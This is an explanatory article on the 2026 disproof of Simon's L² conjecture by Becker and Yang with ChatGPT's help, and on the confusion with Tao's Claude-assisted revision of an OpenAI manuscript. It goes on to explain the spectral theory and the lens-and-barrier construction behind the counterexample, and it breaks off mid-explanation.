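# ChatGPT's part in disproving Simon's L² conjecture, and Terence Tao's use of Claude to revise an OpenAI manuscript

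## Two events of October 2026 that one headline joined

Simon's L² conjecture, in mathematical physics, concerns quantum particles in a force field that fades with distance. Barry Simon posed it in 2000 as Problem 8 on a list of open questions for the new century. Roughly, he expected that if the field is weak enough on average, some waves can still escape to infinity. In October 2026, the mathematicians Simon Becker of Bocconi University in Milan and Mengxuan Yang of Texas A&M University disproved the conjecture in the paper *Lenses Make Many Points*. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, found much of the argument.

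The same week, it emerged that Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had used Claude, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to revise a different manuscript. An OpenAI model had written that manuscript, which was about Landau–Siegel zeros. A Landau–Siegel zero is a hypothetical real zero, very close to 1, of a Dirichlet L-function, one of the functions number theorists use to study prime numbers.

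On 26 October the Chinese technology news outlet 36Kr put both events into one headline, and many readers took them for a single story. No known account supports the idea that Tao used Claude to repair ChatGPT's disproof, though someone who sees only the headline can easily conclude that. Becker and Yang open their paper with a disclosure of how they worked, in which they name no AI system except ChatGPT and mention no third mathematician. The only Tao in their reference list is Z. Tao, who wrote lecture notes on condensed matter physics with M. Zworski.

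The two events do have a looser link. On 6 October OpenAI published several hundred AI-written manuscripts on open mathematical problems. Becker and Yang write that their interest in the conjecture revived because it was among the few of Barry Simon's problems that OpenAI had left untouched. Tao, by contrast, revised a manuscript that OpenAI's model had already written. Three AI systems were involved, two of them from the same company, which probably made the events easier to confuse.

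| | Simon's L² conjecture | Landau–Siegel zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Mathematical physics | Number theory |
| Source of the argument | ChatGPT, in discussion with Becker and Yang | An internal OpenAI model |
| In OpenAI's October release? | No | Yes |
| Who reworked the text | Becker and Yang, with ChatGPT's help in the final editing | Tao, with Claude |

### The order of events

- 6 October: OpenAI published its manuscripts. Retraction Watch, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), counted 722 of them, on 372 problems. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI credited the results to an internal frontier model, meaning an advanced system that it had not yet released to the public.
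- 7 October: OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of an error. The same day a group of mathematicians condemned the whole release in the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), and Tao reposted the statement on his blog.
- 19 and 20 October: Tao's blog carried two posts on arguments that rule out Siegel zeros, the subject of the manuscript that Tao revised.
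- About 23 October: Becker and Yang's paper was online.
- 24 October: Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited mathematicians to join a public project for rewriting OpenAI's manuscripts. Their invitation, too, appeared on Tao's blog.
- 26 October: 36Kr published the article with the joint headline.

Becker and Yang write of the problems that OpenAI left untouched. If they mean the release of 6 October, it took them about seventeen days to go from renewed interest to a finished paper disproving the conjecture. Barry Simon's question had by then been open for 26 years.

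Tao's blog is probably a second source of confusion. The statement of 7 October and the invitation of 24 October are both guest posts, which Tao marked as such, and neither gives his own opinion. In the statement, the Association for Human Mathematics urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, whereas in the invitation, Nellore and colleagues ask them to spend their time improving OpenAI's texts. Above the association's statement, a protest against AI-written mathematics, Tao noted that AI had converted it from another file format.

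36Kr also got the association's name wrong, calling it the "Alliance of Human Mathematicians", apparently through a translation error. The error matters a little because that name sounds like a body that represents the profession. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, stressed that the association's members speak for themselves and not for mathematicians as a whole. The 36Kr article is good evidence of where the mix-up began, but Becker and Yang's paper, OpenAI's announcement and the posts on Tao's blog are better sources for what happened.

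### Conjectures, counterexamples and preprints

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that someone has good reason to believe but nobody has proved. Many conjectures are universal, meaning they make a claim about every object of a certain kind. Barry Simon's is about potentials, which are functions that give a particle's potential energy at each point in space. A force acts on the particle only where that energy changes from one point to the next, and the steeper the change, the stronger the force. The conjecture covers every potential whose total strength, by a particular measure of how far its values are from zero, is finite.

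One counterexample is enough to disprove a universal claim. A counterexample is an object that meets the claim's conditions but lacks the stated property. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upward holds for the first forty values, from 0 to 39. But at n = 40 the formula gives 1681, which is 41 × 41, so the claim is false.

Anyone can check 1681 in a few seconds. The counterexample to Simon's conjecture is a potential on all of space, with infinitely many pieces at ever larger distances, and checking it means proving that its total strength is finite and that no wave escapes from it. Becker and Yang prove the first with a few lines of estimates for each of the basic cases, but the second takes up most of the paper.

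A single counterexample in one dimension would have disproved the conjecture as Barry Simon stated it. Becker and Yang construct one in every dimension from two upward, and they can make the potential as weak as they like. The obvious repair, restricting the conjecture to potentials below some fixed strength, therefore fails.

Their paper is a preprint, a manuscript that authors make public themselves without waiting for a journal to review it. Mathematicians normally announce results this way, and being a preprint is not evidence for or against a proof. But because a preprint appears before referees have checked it, finding any mistakes is left to the authors and then to whoever reads it.

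OpenAI's manuscripts are preprints too, and one of them had a sign error. Retraction Watch reported that the error invalidated that manuscript's argument and a construction on which two others depended. All three were removed less than 24 hours after release, whereas journals can take years to retract a paper. Errors spread this way when one model writes many texts that build on each other.

The two sets of preprints differ in who vouches for them. Becker and Yang thoroughly rewrote the argument and take full responsibility for the mathematics in their paper. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of its proofs, if any.

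### What Lean checks

OpenAI offered another kind of assurance for many of those proofs, though not all, by publishing versions in Lean, a formal language for computer-checked proofs. It promised to add more. A person or an AI model translates the definitions, the theorem and the argument into Lean's notation. A small program at the core of Lean, the kernel, then tests whether each step, however plausible, follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. The kernel would reject a sign error like the one of 7 October if the faulty argument were written out in Lean.

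When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal theorem is true, but it may not be the theorem that people care about. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, an online collection of research papers in Lean form, comes with a warning that although the kernel has accepted the proofs, people still have to verify that each formal statement matches the one in the original paper.

An exaggerated example shows what can go wrong. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone carelessly defined "prime" so that every odd number qualified, including 1, the theorem would have a one-line proof, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept this proof because nothing in it is false, but it would have nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture. Real mismatches are subtler, but finding them also requires someone who knows the subject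 to read the definitions and the final statement. A Lean certificate is so valuable because this is far less work than reading the whole proof.

Lean also doesn't fix bad writing. The clearest example from October is OpenAI's Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous statement in computer science about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the same result for much of her career, tried to read the paper on the evening of its release. In messages that her husband, Aaronson, published with his post, she called it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". When she needed two basic properties of a device at the center of the proof, she asked Astra, an OpenAI model, which pieced them together from claims all over the paper.

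The complaint lasted beyond that single evening, when experts could have been struggling only because the proof was new. Nearly four weeks later, in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) credited OpenAI's papers with some tremendous ideas but found them "atrociously written". He also objected that the papers fail to give earlier mathematicians proper credit and that some of them are wrong. Lean can settle only the last objection, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether anyone can follow it or whether it credits the people whose ideas it uses.

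This is why Tao had work to do on the Landau–Siegel manuscript. Even a correct proof has to be made readable, which is a different job from checking it. Becker and Yang's paper does not use Lean. Their proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, which other specialists can read and check.

### Repositories and pull requests

OpenAI put its manuscripts in a repository on the website GitHub instead of sending them to a journal or one of the usual preprint servers. A repository is a shared collection of files with a record of every change, and programmers have used them for decades. OpenAI set out rules there for revising and citing the papers.

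A manuscript in a repository can change from one day to the next, whereas a published journal article changes only through formal corrections. Two people arguing about "the OpenAI proof" may therefore be reading different versions. But anyone can look up what changed and when in the repository's record. OpenAI announced its three withdrawals in a history file there.

Outsiders normally cannot change the files in someone else's repository directly. They make a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's maintainers accept or reject. In a January 2026 thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), in which Tao also took part, a project maintainer explained the basic procedure to Harald Helfgott, a number theorist and self-described Git novice. Helfgott was to edit the file and press a button marked "Commit changes", which would create a pull request that the maintainer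 or a colleague could approve later.

By late October, readers might confuse OpenAI's own repository with oai-math-revised, where volunteers rewrite OpenAI's manuscripts. OpenAI does not run oai-math-revised. Nellore and colleagues opened it to students, postdocs, professors and enthusiasts, saying that the originals can be hard to understand and can have incomplete citations. They also asked for volunteers to serve as administrators and reviewers for the branches of mathematics they know. When a maintainer accepts a rewritten proof, one person has judged it better than the original, and the reliability of that judgment depends on how well the person knows the field.

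## What Simon's L² conjecture says and why it was believed

### A particle in a potential

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function ψ on space, and |ψ(x)|² is the probability density for finding the particle at x. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the integral of |ψ|² over all of space has to be finite. Mathematicians call functions with this property square-integrable and write L² for the set of them. The L² in the conjecture's name refers to a similar condition on the potential.

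The Schrödinger operator −Δ + V gives the particle's energy. The V term multiplies ψ(x) by V(x), the potential energy at x. The −Δ term is minus the sum of ψ's second derivatives along the coordinate axes. It gives the kinetic energy, because a faster particle's wave oscillates more rapidly and so has larger second derivatives. In one dimension, the second derivative of the wave eⁱᵏˣ is −k² times the wave, so −Δ multiplies the wave by k², which is the particle's kinetic energy in suitable units.

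The spectrum is the set of energies that the operator allows. It includes every eigenvalue, meaning an energy E for which some nonzero, square-integrable ψ, called an eigenfunction, solves (−Δ + V)ψ = Eψ. A free particle, with V = 0 everywhere, has no eigenvalues. The wave eⁱᵏˣ solves the equation with E = k², but its size is 1 everywhere, so it isn't square-integrable. If the wave fades out gradually enough at a great distance, it becomes square-integrable and solves the equation with as small an error as one likes. Energies with such approximate solutions also belong to the spectrum, so a free particle's spectrum is every energy from 0 upward.

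### Three types of spectrum

The set of allowed energies does not determine whether a particle escapes. Becker and Yang's counterexample has exactly the same spectrum as a free particle, but no particle escapes. Escape depends on the state's probability distribution over the allowed energies, which splits in exactly one way into an absolutely continuous, a pure point and a singular continuous part.

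The absolutely continuous part has a density, as the normal distribution does. Waves built from it escape, so the chance of finding the particle within any fixed distance of the origin tends to zero over time. A free particle's spectrum is entirely of this type.

The pure point part consists of individual energies, called eigenvalues, each with a positive probability. An eigenfunction keeps its shape forever, so for a state built from eigenfunctions, a large enough ball keeps the probability of finding the particle outside it as small as we like at all times. A particle on a spring, with V(x) = x² in one dimension, has the eigenvalues 1, 3, 5 and so on, and no other spectrum. It stays confined because the potential rises without limit on both sides. But eigenvalues can also lie so densely that every interval of positive energies contains one. This less intuitive kind of pure point spectrum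 can occur even when the potential tends to zero at infinity, and it is the kind that matters for the conjecture.

The singular continuous part gives zero probability to each single energy, yet all of its probability lies in a set of energies whose total length is zero. The standard example of such a set is the Cantor set, which is formed by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on without end. A particle in a singular continuous state leaves every bounded region on average over time, but it may keep coming back.

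David Pearson constructed potentials on a line that have this effect. Each repeats one bump at ever wider spacing, with heights a₁, a₂, a₃, … that shrink to zero. *Spectral Properties of Schrödinger Operators with Decaying Potentials*, a 2007 survey by Denisov and Kiselev, gives the sharp form of the result. If the sum of the squares aₙ² is finite, the spectrum at positive energies is purely absolutely continuous, and if the sum is infinite, it is purely singular continuous. The particle therefore escapes when the heights are 1/n, but not when they are 1/√n.

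A rough calculation shows where the squares come from. A weak bump of height a sends back a wave whose amplitude is proportional to a. Probability is amplitude squared, so the probability that the bump turns the particle back is proportional to a². Part of the wave gets past all the bumps only if these probabilities have a finite sum.

### The statement of the conjecture

Simon's L² conjecture extends this rule about squares to two or more dimensions. Let d, the dimension of space, be at least 2, and let V be a real-valued potential for which the integral

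∫ |x|¹⁻ᵈ |V(x)|² dx

over all of space is finite. Then, according to the conjecture, −Δ + V has absolutely continuous spectrum of infinite multiplicity at almost every positive energy.

The weight |x|¹⁻ᵈ cancels the growth in the area of a sphere of radius r, which is proportional to rᵈ⁻¹. Without the weight, distant regions would count for more simply because they are larger. In polar coordinates, the condition integrates V² over all directions at each distance r, and then over r from 0 to infinity. It therefore treats distance from the origin like position on a half-line.

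"Infinite multiplicity" refers to the number of independent waves at one energy. A free particle on a line has two, one travelling left and one right. In the plane or in space it has infinitely many, since a wave of given energy can travel in any direction. The conjecture is that infinitely many remain when the potential is added. "Almost every" allows exceptional energies, as long as the set of them has total length zero. V also has to be regular enough near each point for the operator to make sense. Any bounded potential is regular enough, and Becker and Yang's is bounded and smooth.

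The potential V(x) = 1/(1 + |x|)ᵝ shows how much decay the condition requires. Because V is the same in all directions, the condition's integral equals the area of the unit sphere times the integral of 1/(1 + r)²ᵝ from 0 to infinity. The integral over r is 1/(2β − 1) if β is greater than 1/2 and infinite otherwise, so the threshold is 1/2 in every dimension. In the plane, where the unit circle has length 2π, the condition's integral is 2π for β = 1, 10π for β = 0.6 and 100π for β = 0.51. At β = 1/2 it diverges, but only logarithmically.

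The condition restricts potentials much less when they depend on direction. Suppose a potential in the plane equals 1 inside a thin sliver around one axis, starting at r = 1, and 0 everywhere else. If the sliver's angular width at distance r is 1/r², the integral in the condition reduces to the integral of 1/r² from 1 to infinity, which is 1. The condition therefore holds, although the potential never weakens along that axis. Denisov and Kiselev noted that a permitted potential can even grow in some directions, but they took its decay on average as a reason to find the conjecture plausible. In hindsight, this reasoning was weak because a potential that is small on average can still be strong where the waves go.

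### The problem list of 2000 and the restatement of 2019

Barry Simon's *Schrodinger Operators in the Twenty-First Century* (2000) lists fifteen open problems, mainly about quantum transport (how particles move through a medium) and the energies of systems held together by electrical forces. Simon wrote it for a book connected with that year's congress of the International Association of Mathematical Physics. According to MathWorld's *Simon's Problems*, the list followed a 1984 list that included thirteen problems involving Schrödinger operators.

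The list became a reference point for the field. Artur Avila received a Fields Medal in 2014 partly for solving three of its problems. One of them, the "ten martini problem", was to prove that the spectrum of a particular operator is always a Cantor set. Problems 7 and 8 concern slowly decaying potentials. In Problem 7, Barry Simon asked whether a potential on a half-line that decays faster than 1/√x can have some singular continuous spectrum. Sergey Denisov and Alexander Kiselev showed within a few years that it can. In Problem 8, he asked for a proof that the absolutely continuous spectrum survives, which suggests he was fairly confident of the answer.

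Simon (2019) returned to Problem 8 at the end of a long review of the work of Tosio Kato, who founded the mathematical theory of Schrödinger operators in 1951. *Tosio Kato's work on non-relativistic quantum mechanics, Part 2* presents it as one of two open conjectures in areas that had interested Kato, with the same mathematical statement as in 2000. Simon reported that several people had worked hard on it without success, although some had published weaker results.

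He also suggested that it would be worth settling the narrower question of whether the conclusion holds for every potential bounded by a constant times 1/(1 + |x|)ᵝ, for some fixed β between 1/2 and 1. Such a bound rules out slivers like the one above, because it forces the potential to decay in every direction. Becker and Yang's counterexample does not answer this question, because their potential exceeds any such bound in places.

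Their result is also easy to confuse with one from September. *Separation for Schrödinger Operators. A Counterexample to Simon's Conjecture* (Perelmuter, 2026) disproved a different conjecture of Barry Simon's, from 1983, about potentials that blow up at the origin in five or more dimensions.

### The evidence from one dimension

Between 1959 and 1975, Kato, S. T. Kuroda and Shmuel Agmon settled the matter for potentials that decay quickly. They showed that if |V(x)| is at most a constant times 1/(1 + |x|)ᵝ with β greater than 1, the absolutely continuous spectrum still fills the positive half-line, in any dimension. Because β exceeds 1, the integral of V along a ray is finite, so the potential shifts the phase of an outgoing wave by a finite total amount, and far from the origin the wave looks like a free one.

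At β = 1 that argument fails, since the phase shift can grow without limit. But a phase shift moves a wave's crests and troughs and doesn't by itself reflect the wave. Nobody knew how slowly a potential could decay before it destroyed all of the absolutely continuous spectrum.

Random potentials gave a first indication. Suppose a potential on a half-line has one bump in each unit interval, and the height of the nth bump is a mean-zero random number divided by nᵅ. If α is greater than 1/2, the spectrum at positive energies is purely absolutely continuous with probability one. If α is less than 1/2, it is pure point with probability one, so a potential can fade to zero at infinity and still keep a particle from escaping. If α equals 1/2, the spectrum is a mixture of pure point and singular continuous. François Delyon, Barry Simon and Bernard Souillard proved the first result of this kind, for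 a discrete version of the problem, and Shinichi Kotani and Naomasa Ushiroya treated a continuous one.

The transition at 1/2 matches Pearson's, since the sum of the squares 1/n²ᵅ is finite exactly when α exceeds 1/2. But random and widely spaced bumps are special cases, and a potential designed to disrupt the spectrum might disrupt it more at the same strength. In the mid-1990s Barry Simon pointed his graduate students to the gap between 1/2 and 1, and in 1994 he posed it as a problem at an international congress in Paris.

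In one dimension, Kiselev showed in 1996 that the absolutely continuous spectrum survives whenever β is greater than 3/4. Two years later Michael Christ and Kiselev, and independently Christian Remling, extended this to every β above 1/2. The threshold could go no lower, because Remling had already published examples with β below 1/2 and no absolutely continuous spectrum. Barry Simon later described this behavior as in a sense generic for β below 1/2, meaning that one should expect it of a typical potential there.

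Percy Deift and Rowan Killip, who was then Barry Simon's doctoral student, removed the need for any particular rate of decay in 1999. They proved that every square-integrable potential on the line leaves the absolutely continuous spectrum in place. Their proof starts from an identity that holds for potentials that vanish outside a bounded interval:

∫ k² log|a(k)| dk + (2π/3) Σ |Eⱼ|^(3/2) = (π/8) ∫ V(x)² dx

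Here 1/|a(k)|² is the probability that an incoming particle with energy k² passes through the potential, and the Eⱼ are the negative eigenvalues. A probability is at most 1, so log|a(k)| is never negative, and both terms on the left are zero or more. The right side therefore limits the total reflection across all energies. If the potential blocked an entire range of energies, log|a(k)| would be infinite there, and so would the left side, which is impossible when the integral of V² is finite.

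To handle a potential that extends to infinity, Deift and Killip cut it off at greater and greater distances. The same bound holds for every truncated version, and in the limit it gives a lower bound on the density of the energy distribution. That density can therefore be zero only on a set of energies of length zero.

Deift and Killip's theorem does not exclude other types of spectrum. In an early example, Eugene Wigner and John von Neumann found a potential close to 8 sin(2x)/x at large distances that has an eigenvalue at energy 1. Sergei Naboko and Barry Simon later constructed potentials that decay only slightly more slowly than 1/x and have eigenvalues densely spread over all positive energies. Some of these potentials are square-integrable, so by the theorem they also have absolutely continuous spectrum at the same energies. To disprove the conjecture in higher dimensions, someone therefore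 had to eliminate the absolutely continuous spectrum, not just produce many eigenvalues.

Denisov and Kiselev wrote that Deift and Killip's technique has "a certain air of magic about it", and they had a mathematical reason. By a classical theorem of von Neumann and Kuroda, adding a suitable second operator gives any operator of this general type pure point spectrum, and the addition can be as small as one likes in a sense that also involves sums of squares. So even a very small addition can destroy all the absolutely continuous spectrum. In one dimension, potentials are much less destructive than general additions of the same size, but the proof depends on a special identity, and no known general principle explained it.

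### Why radial potentials behave like one dimension

The step from one dimension to many is easy when V depends only on the distance r. In three dimensions one writes the wave as u(r)/r times a function of direction. The directional functions, called spherical harmonics, come in groups numbered l = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with more rapid variation around the sphere for larger l. Each of them leads to its own equation on the half-line:

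−u″ + [l(l + 1)/r² + V(r)]u = Eu

The term l(l + 1)/r² is the centrifugal effect familiar from planetary orbits. Its square is proportional to 1/r⁴, which has a finite integral away from the origin, and behavior near the origin does not affect escape to infinity. For a radial potential, Barry Simon's condition reduces to V(r)² having a finite integral over r. Deift and Killip's theorem therefore gives absolutely continuous spectrum for each of these equations. Because there are infinitely many of them, the multiplicity is infinite, which proves the conjecture for radial potentials.

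Radial examples also show that the condition cannot be much weaker. Some random potentials on the half-line decay like 1/√r and have no absolutely continuous spectrum. Using one of them at distance r in every direction gives a potential in d dimensions that just fails the condition and also has no absolutely continuous spectrum.

When V depends on direction, the equations no longer separate, and V mixes waves with different angular patterns. *Schrödinger operators with matrix potentials* proves that Deift and Killip's conclusion holds, with the full multiplicity, for any finite number of waves on a half-line coupled by a square-integrable potential. A version of the conjecture with only finitely many angular patterns is therefore true. Higher dimensions are hard because there are infinitely many patterns, and the centrifugal terms that distinguish them fade as r grows, so a weak potential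 can mix very many patterns at once far out.

### What was known in higher dimensions

Two related problems had been resolved as Barry Simon hoped. One concerns the Dirac operator, the relativistic counterpart of the Schrödinger operator for particles such as electrons. Denisov proved the analogous statement for this operator in three dimensions, for a bounded potential of a certain form and under the same integral condition.

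The other replaces space with an infinite tree in which every point has two descendants, so there are 2ⁿ points at distance n from the root. *Multidimensional L2 Conjecture* (Denisov, 2012) explained that the conjecture's analogue holds there too, in a stronger form. It is enough that the squares of V have a finite sum along a set of paths that a random walker, choosing left or right at each step, has a positive chance of following. But the tree was probably a misleading guide, because a wave on a tree can only get from one branch to another by going back to where they split, whereas in the plane a potential can push an outgoing wave sideways.

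Oleg Safronov in 2008 and Denisov in 2012 surveyed the partial results for the Schrödinger operator itself. Most of these results allow slow decay but require an extra condition. In *Absolutely Continuous Spectrum of Multidimensional Schrödinger Operator*, Denisov proved in 2004 that in three dimensions the absolutely continuous spectrum fills the positive half-line if V is the divergence of a vector field and both the field and V decay faster than 1/√r. This decay is nearly the slowest the conjecture would permit, but the divergence condition forces V to oscillate, so its positive and negative parts largely cancel.

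Ari Laptev, Naboko and Safronov developed a different method that reduces the problem to the lowest angular pattern and applies one-dimensional tools to it. In three dimensions, it covers potentials that decay faster than 1/r^(3/4), again with an additional requirement that implies either oscillation or faster decay.

In 2005, Galina Perelman proved a case of the conjecture that doesn't require the potential to oscillate. Her potentials, in three dimensions, can decay at any rate faster than 1/√r, but r times the part of the gradient perpendicular to the radius must decay equally fast, so they change very little with direction. Such a potential mostly delays outgoing waves instead of deflecting them. Denisov later proved the conjecture for potentials that are nonzero only on thin concentric shells with enormous gaps between them, provided that the squares of their maximum strengths have a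 finite sum.

A theorem very close to the conjecture holds for potentials that are nowhere negative. If V is bounded and continuous and the integral of V(x)/(1 + |x|ᵈ⁻¹) is finite, the absolutely continuous spectrum survives, no matter how V depends on direction. Apart from a harmless change near the origin, this integral condition is Barry Simon's with V in place of V². Where V is small, V² is much smaller, so Simon's condition admits many more potentials. Becker and Yang's potential is also nowhere negative, so it must be one that only Simon's condition admits.

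None of these results covered a slowly decaying potential that doesn't oscillate, isn't nearly radial and has no huge gaps. Denisov wrote that for decay even slightly slower than 1/r, with no further assumption, "nothing is known". In one dimension, by contrast, the answer was complete down to 1/√r. Denisov called the outlook for settling the full conjecture "rather negative" and estimated from recent publications that at most three mathematicians were actively working on it. The conjecture stood until 2026 partly because few people had tested it outside the cases already covered, where it was most likely to fail.

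Denisov did identify the right thing to study, which was how concentrated an outgoing wave can become. To understand slowly decaying potentials in the plane, he proposed studying a simpler equation for how the wave is distributed over directions as it moves away from the origin. He guessed that at typical energies the wave would not concentrate much, so any sizable range of directions would always keep a share of it. Becker and Yang's lens gathers waves into a narrow range of directions, but its potential decays too slowly to refute Denisov's guess, which was about potentials that decay faster than 1/√r in every direction.

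## How the counterexample traps waves at small cost

### The theorem

Becker and Yang prove their theorem for every dimension d from 2 upward and every number σ with 0 ≤ σ < 1/3. There is a smooth, bounded, nowhere negative potential V for which −Δ + V has the spectrum [0, ∞), the same as a free particle's, but no continuous part of either type, so the spectrum is pure point. Both the greatest height of V and the integral

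∫ |x|^(1−d+σ) |V(x)|² dx

can be as small as one likes.

At σ = 0 this is the integral in Barry Simon's condition. A positive σ gives distant regions more weight, so the integral is finite for fewer potentials. For instance, if V decays like 1/rᵝ in all directions, the far part of the integral is finite only when β exceeds (1 + σ)/2. That threshold rises from 1/2 toward 2/3 as σ increases from 0 toward 1/3. So the conjecture would have been false even if Simon had required noticeably faster decay on average.

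The main part of Becker and Yang's construction is in the plane, and they build the potentials for higher dimensions from the planar one. Here, the cost of a potential means the integral for the plane, with σ = 0. According to the conjecture, no potential of finite cost can trap every wave.

### Why full rings cost too much

The obvious way to trap a particle is to surround the origin with a reflecting ring. Each ring leaks a little, so a complete trap needs infinitely many, farther and farther out. A ring of height h and thickness w adds 2πh²w to the weighted integral that Simon's conjecture assumes is finite, whatever the ring's radius.

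Changing the shape of the ring doesn't avoid this. Far from the origin, a wave crosses a ring much as it would on a line, so the identity behind Deift and Killip's theorem, reproduced in Denisov and Kiselev's survey, applies. Suppose a ring lets through at most half of the particles at every energy between 1 and 2. Then log|a(k)| is at least (log 2)/2 for k between 1 and √2, and also for the corresponding negative k. By the identity, the integral of V² across the ring is at least 1.07, so the cost of the whole ring is at least 6.7, and infinitely many such rings have infinite total cost.

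Barriers that cover only one percent of the directions add one percent as much to the L² integral as a full ring. But a wave that spreads out evenly will mostly miss them. So the construction first uses a lens, a weak potential that gathers the outgoing wave into many narrow channels, and then places reflecting barriers only at the ends of those channels.

The trap works only if the wave changes direction. Under the conjecture's hypothesis, V² has a finite integral along almost every straight ray from the origin. If each part of the wave stayed on its own ray, it would face a one-dimensional problem with a square-integrable potential, and by Deift and Killip's theorem some of it would escape. The lens prevents this by redirecting the wave onto the few rays where it can't escape.

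For the same reason, Denisov's theorem about widely separated shells did not rule out the construction. The theorem, from *Wave propagation through sparse potential barriers*, requires the squares of the shells' heights to have a finite sum, where a shell's height is a bound on V over the entire shell. Becker and Yang's planar barriers also stand on widely separated rings, but they reach the same height on every ring, so the squares of the heights have an infinite sum even though the cost, which averages over directions, is finite.

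### The layout of one annulus

Becker and Yang build their potential outward, one annulus at a time. An annulus is the region between two circles with the same center. At each stage, a disk of radius b contains everything built so far. The potential is zero from the edge of that disk out to a radius R of about b³. The lens fills the space from R to 2R, the barriers stand just beyond 2R, and the potential is zero again before 9R/4. The next stage starts with a disk of radius 3R.

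Two more numbers describe the annulus. A is about b² and sets how strong the lens becomes. M is the number of channels, about A^(25/32) when σ = 0. With b = 100, this gives A = 10,000, R = 1,000,000 and M = 1,334.

The long empty stretch lets a weak lens steer the wave. Seen from distance R, the disk of radius b is almost a point, so a wave that comes from it moves almost straight outward. A wave with angular pattern eⁱᵐᶿ has sideways kinetic energy m²/r². At energies around 1, only patterns with m up to roughly b matter, because the rest contribute exponentially little. For b = 100 and r = R, the sideways energy is then at most about 10⁻⁸. The lens at this stage is nowhere higher than 0.01, so it hardly slows a particle of energy 2, but it is still far larger than the sideways energy.

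### The lens

At distance r and angle θ, the lens has the value (M²/r²) W(Mθ), where W is a function with period 2π. One turn around the origin therefore passes through M identical wells. Around the middle of a well, at φ = 0,

W(φ) = 2a(1 − sech²(√a φ)).

The function sech is 1/cosh, a smooth bump that equals 1 at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. W is zero at the middle of the well and rises to a plateau of height 2a. A larger a makes the well deeper and narrower, with a width of about 1/√a. Becker and Yang add a cutoff that joins neighboring wells smoothly.

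This shape is convenient because its lowest-energy state has an exact formula. On a line, that state is g(φ) = sech(√a φ). Differentiating twice and using sech² = 1 − tanh² gives −g″ = a(1 − 2 tanh²(√a φ)) g. The potential term adds 2a tanh²(√a φ) g, so the total is ag, and g is an eigenfunction with energy a. All other states on the line have energy at least 2a, which leaves a gap of size a above the ground state. Becker and Yang show that the gap on the circle is at least a constant times 1 + a.

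The parameter a grows from zero at r = R to A by r = 2R. At r = R there are no wells, and the ground state within one period is constant. The arriving wave is already nearly constant within each period, because for large b it oscillates far fewer times around the circle than the lens does. At r = 2R, the ground state is a narrow peak at the middle of each well. If the wave stays in the ground state all the way, it enters spread out evenly and leaves in M thin channels.

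The wave stays very nearly in the ground state if the wells deepen slowly enough. The same is true of a quantum system whose conditions change slowly compared with the gap above its ground state. Physicists call such a change adiabatic. Usually the conditions change over time, but here they change with distance as the wave travels outward.

The "slowly enough" condition sets a minimum number of channels. Ordinary diffraction spreads a wave with energy around 1 sideways by about √R as it travels a distance R. The channels are R/M apart, up to a constant factor, so M must exceed √R for the wave to adjust to a whole well within the annulus. Becker and Yang take M only slightly larger, about R^0.52.

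The large number of wells also gets around the main difficulty of the general problem in higher dimensions, which is that very many angular patterns mix far out. Denisov called the shrinking energy gaps between the patterns "the key signature of the multidimensional case". He also expected frequencies above √r to become increasingly important far out, and suggested that this might explain the lack of progress on slowly decaying potentials. The lens uses frequencies just above √R. Because it repeats M times per turn, it mixes the pattern m only with m ± M, m ± 2M and so on. For small m, the nearest of these has about M²/r² more energy, which is a wide enough gap for the adiabatic argument.

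The cost of the lens depends on how a grows. Let t = r/R, which runs from 1 to 2 across the lens. If a rose linearly from 0 to A, the integral of a² over t would be A²/3. The cost would then be of order A^(5/8), which grows from one annulus to the next, so the construction would fail. Becker and Yang instead let a grow roughly like 1/(2 − t), so that it stays small for most of the lens and rises steeply just before the end. The integral of a² is then only of order A. For A = 10,000, the integral is about 10,000 instead of 33 million. The steep rise is harmless because the gap grows along with a, and in deep wells the ground state can follow faster changes.

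The wave still deviates from the ground state by an amount of order A^(−1/16), apart from a logarithmic factor. This deviation shrinks very slowly as A grows. For A^(−1/16) to fall to 0.1, A has to be 10¹⁶ and b has to be 100 million. Becker and Yang therefore correct the approximate wave repeatedly. Each correction multiplies the remaining error by about A^(−1/16) log A, so a fixed number of corrections eventually makes the error smaller than any chosen power of 1/R.

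### Where the barriers stand

At the end of the lens, the probability density across a channel is proportional to sech²(√A φ). Becker and Yang put a barrier wherever |φ| is at most A^(−3/8), a region wider than the peak by a factor of A^(1/8). The barrier falls smoothly to zero by |φ| = 2A^(−3/8).

For b = 100, the full-height part of the barriers covers about 1 percent of all directions, and a wave in the exact ground state has 99.6 percent of its probability in those directions. At the next stage, where b = 3 million, the barriers cover about four millionths of the directions, and the share of the wave that misses them is around 10⁻³⁶. Both shares shrink from stage to stage, but the share of the wave that misses the barriers shrinks far faster because the peak has exponential tails.

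The lens keeps its full strength alongside the barriers. Without it, the channels would begin to spread again before the wave had turned around.

### How a low barrier reflects a fast particle

The barriers must stop particles of every energy. A solid wall stops a particle only if it is higher than the particle's energy, so solid walls for all energies would have to grow without limit, and V would not be bounded. Becker and Yang use a solid piece of height 3 for energies up to 2, and pieces no higher than 1 for all energies above that.

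A potential of height 1 can reflect a particle of energy 2 if the potential rises and falls at the right spacing. The paper proves this with a two-step pattern. A wave of energy 2 has wave number k₀ = √2 where the potential is 0, and k₁ = √(2 − 1) = 1 where it is 1. The potential is 0 for a quarter of a wavelength, π/(2k₀) ≈ 1.11, then 1 for a quarter of a wavelength, π/(2k₁) ≈ 1.57, and the pattern repeats.

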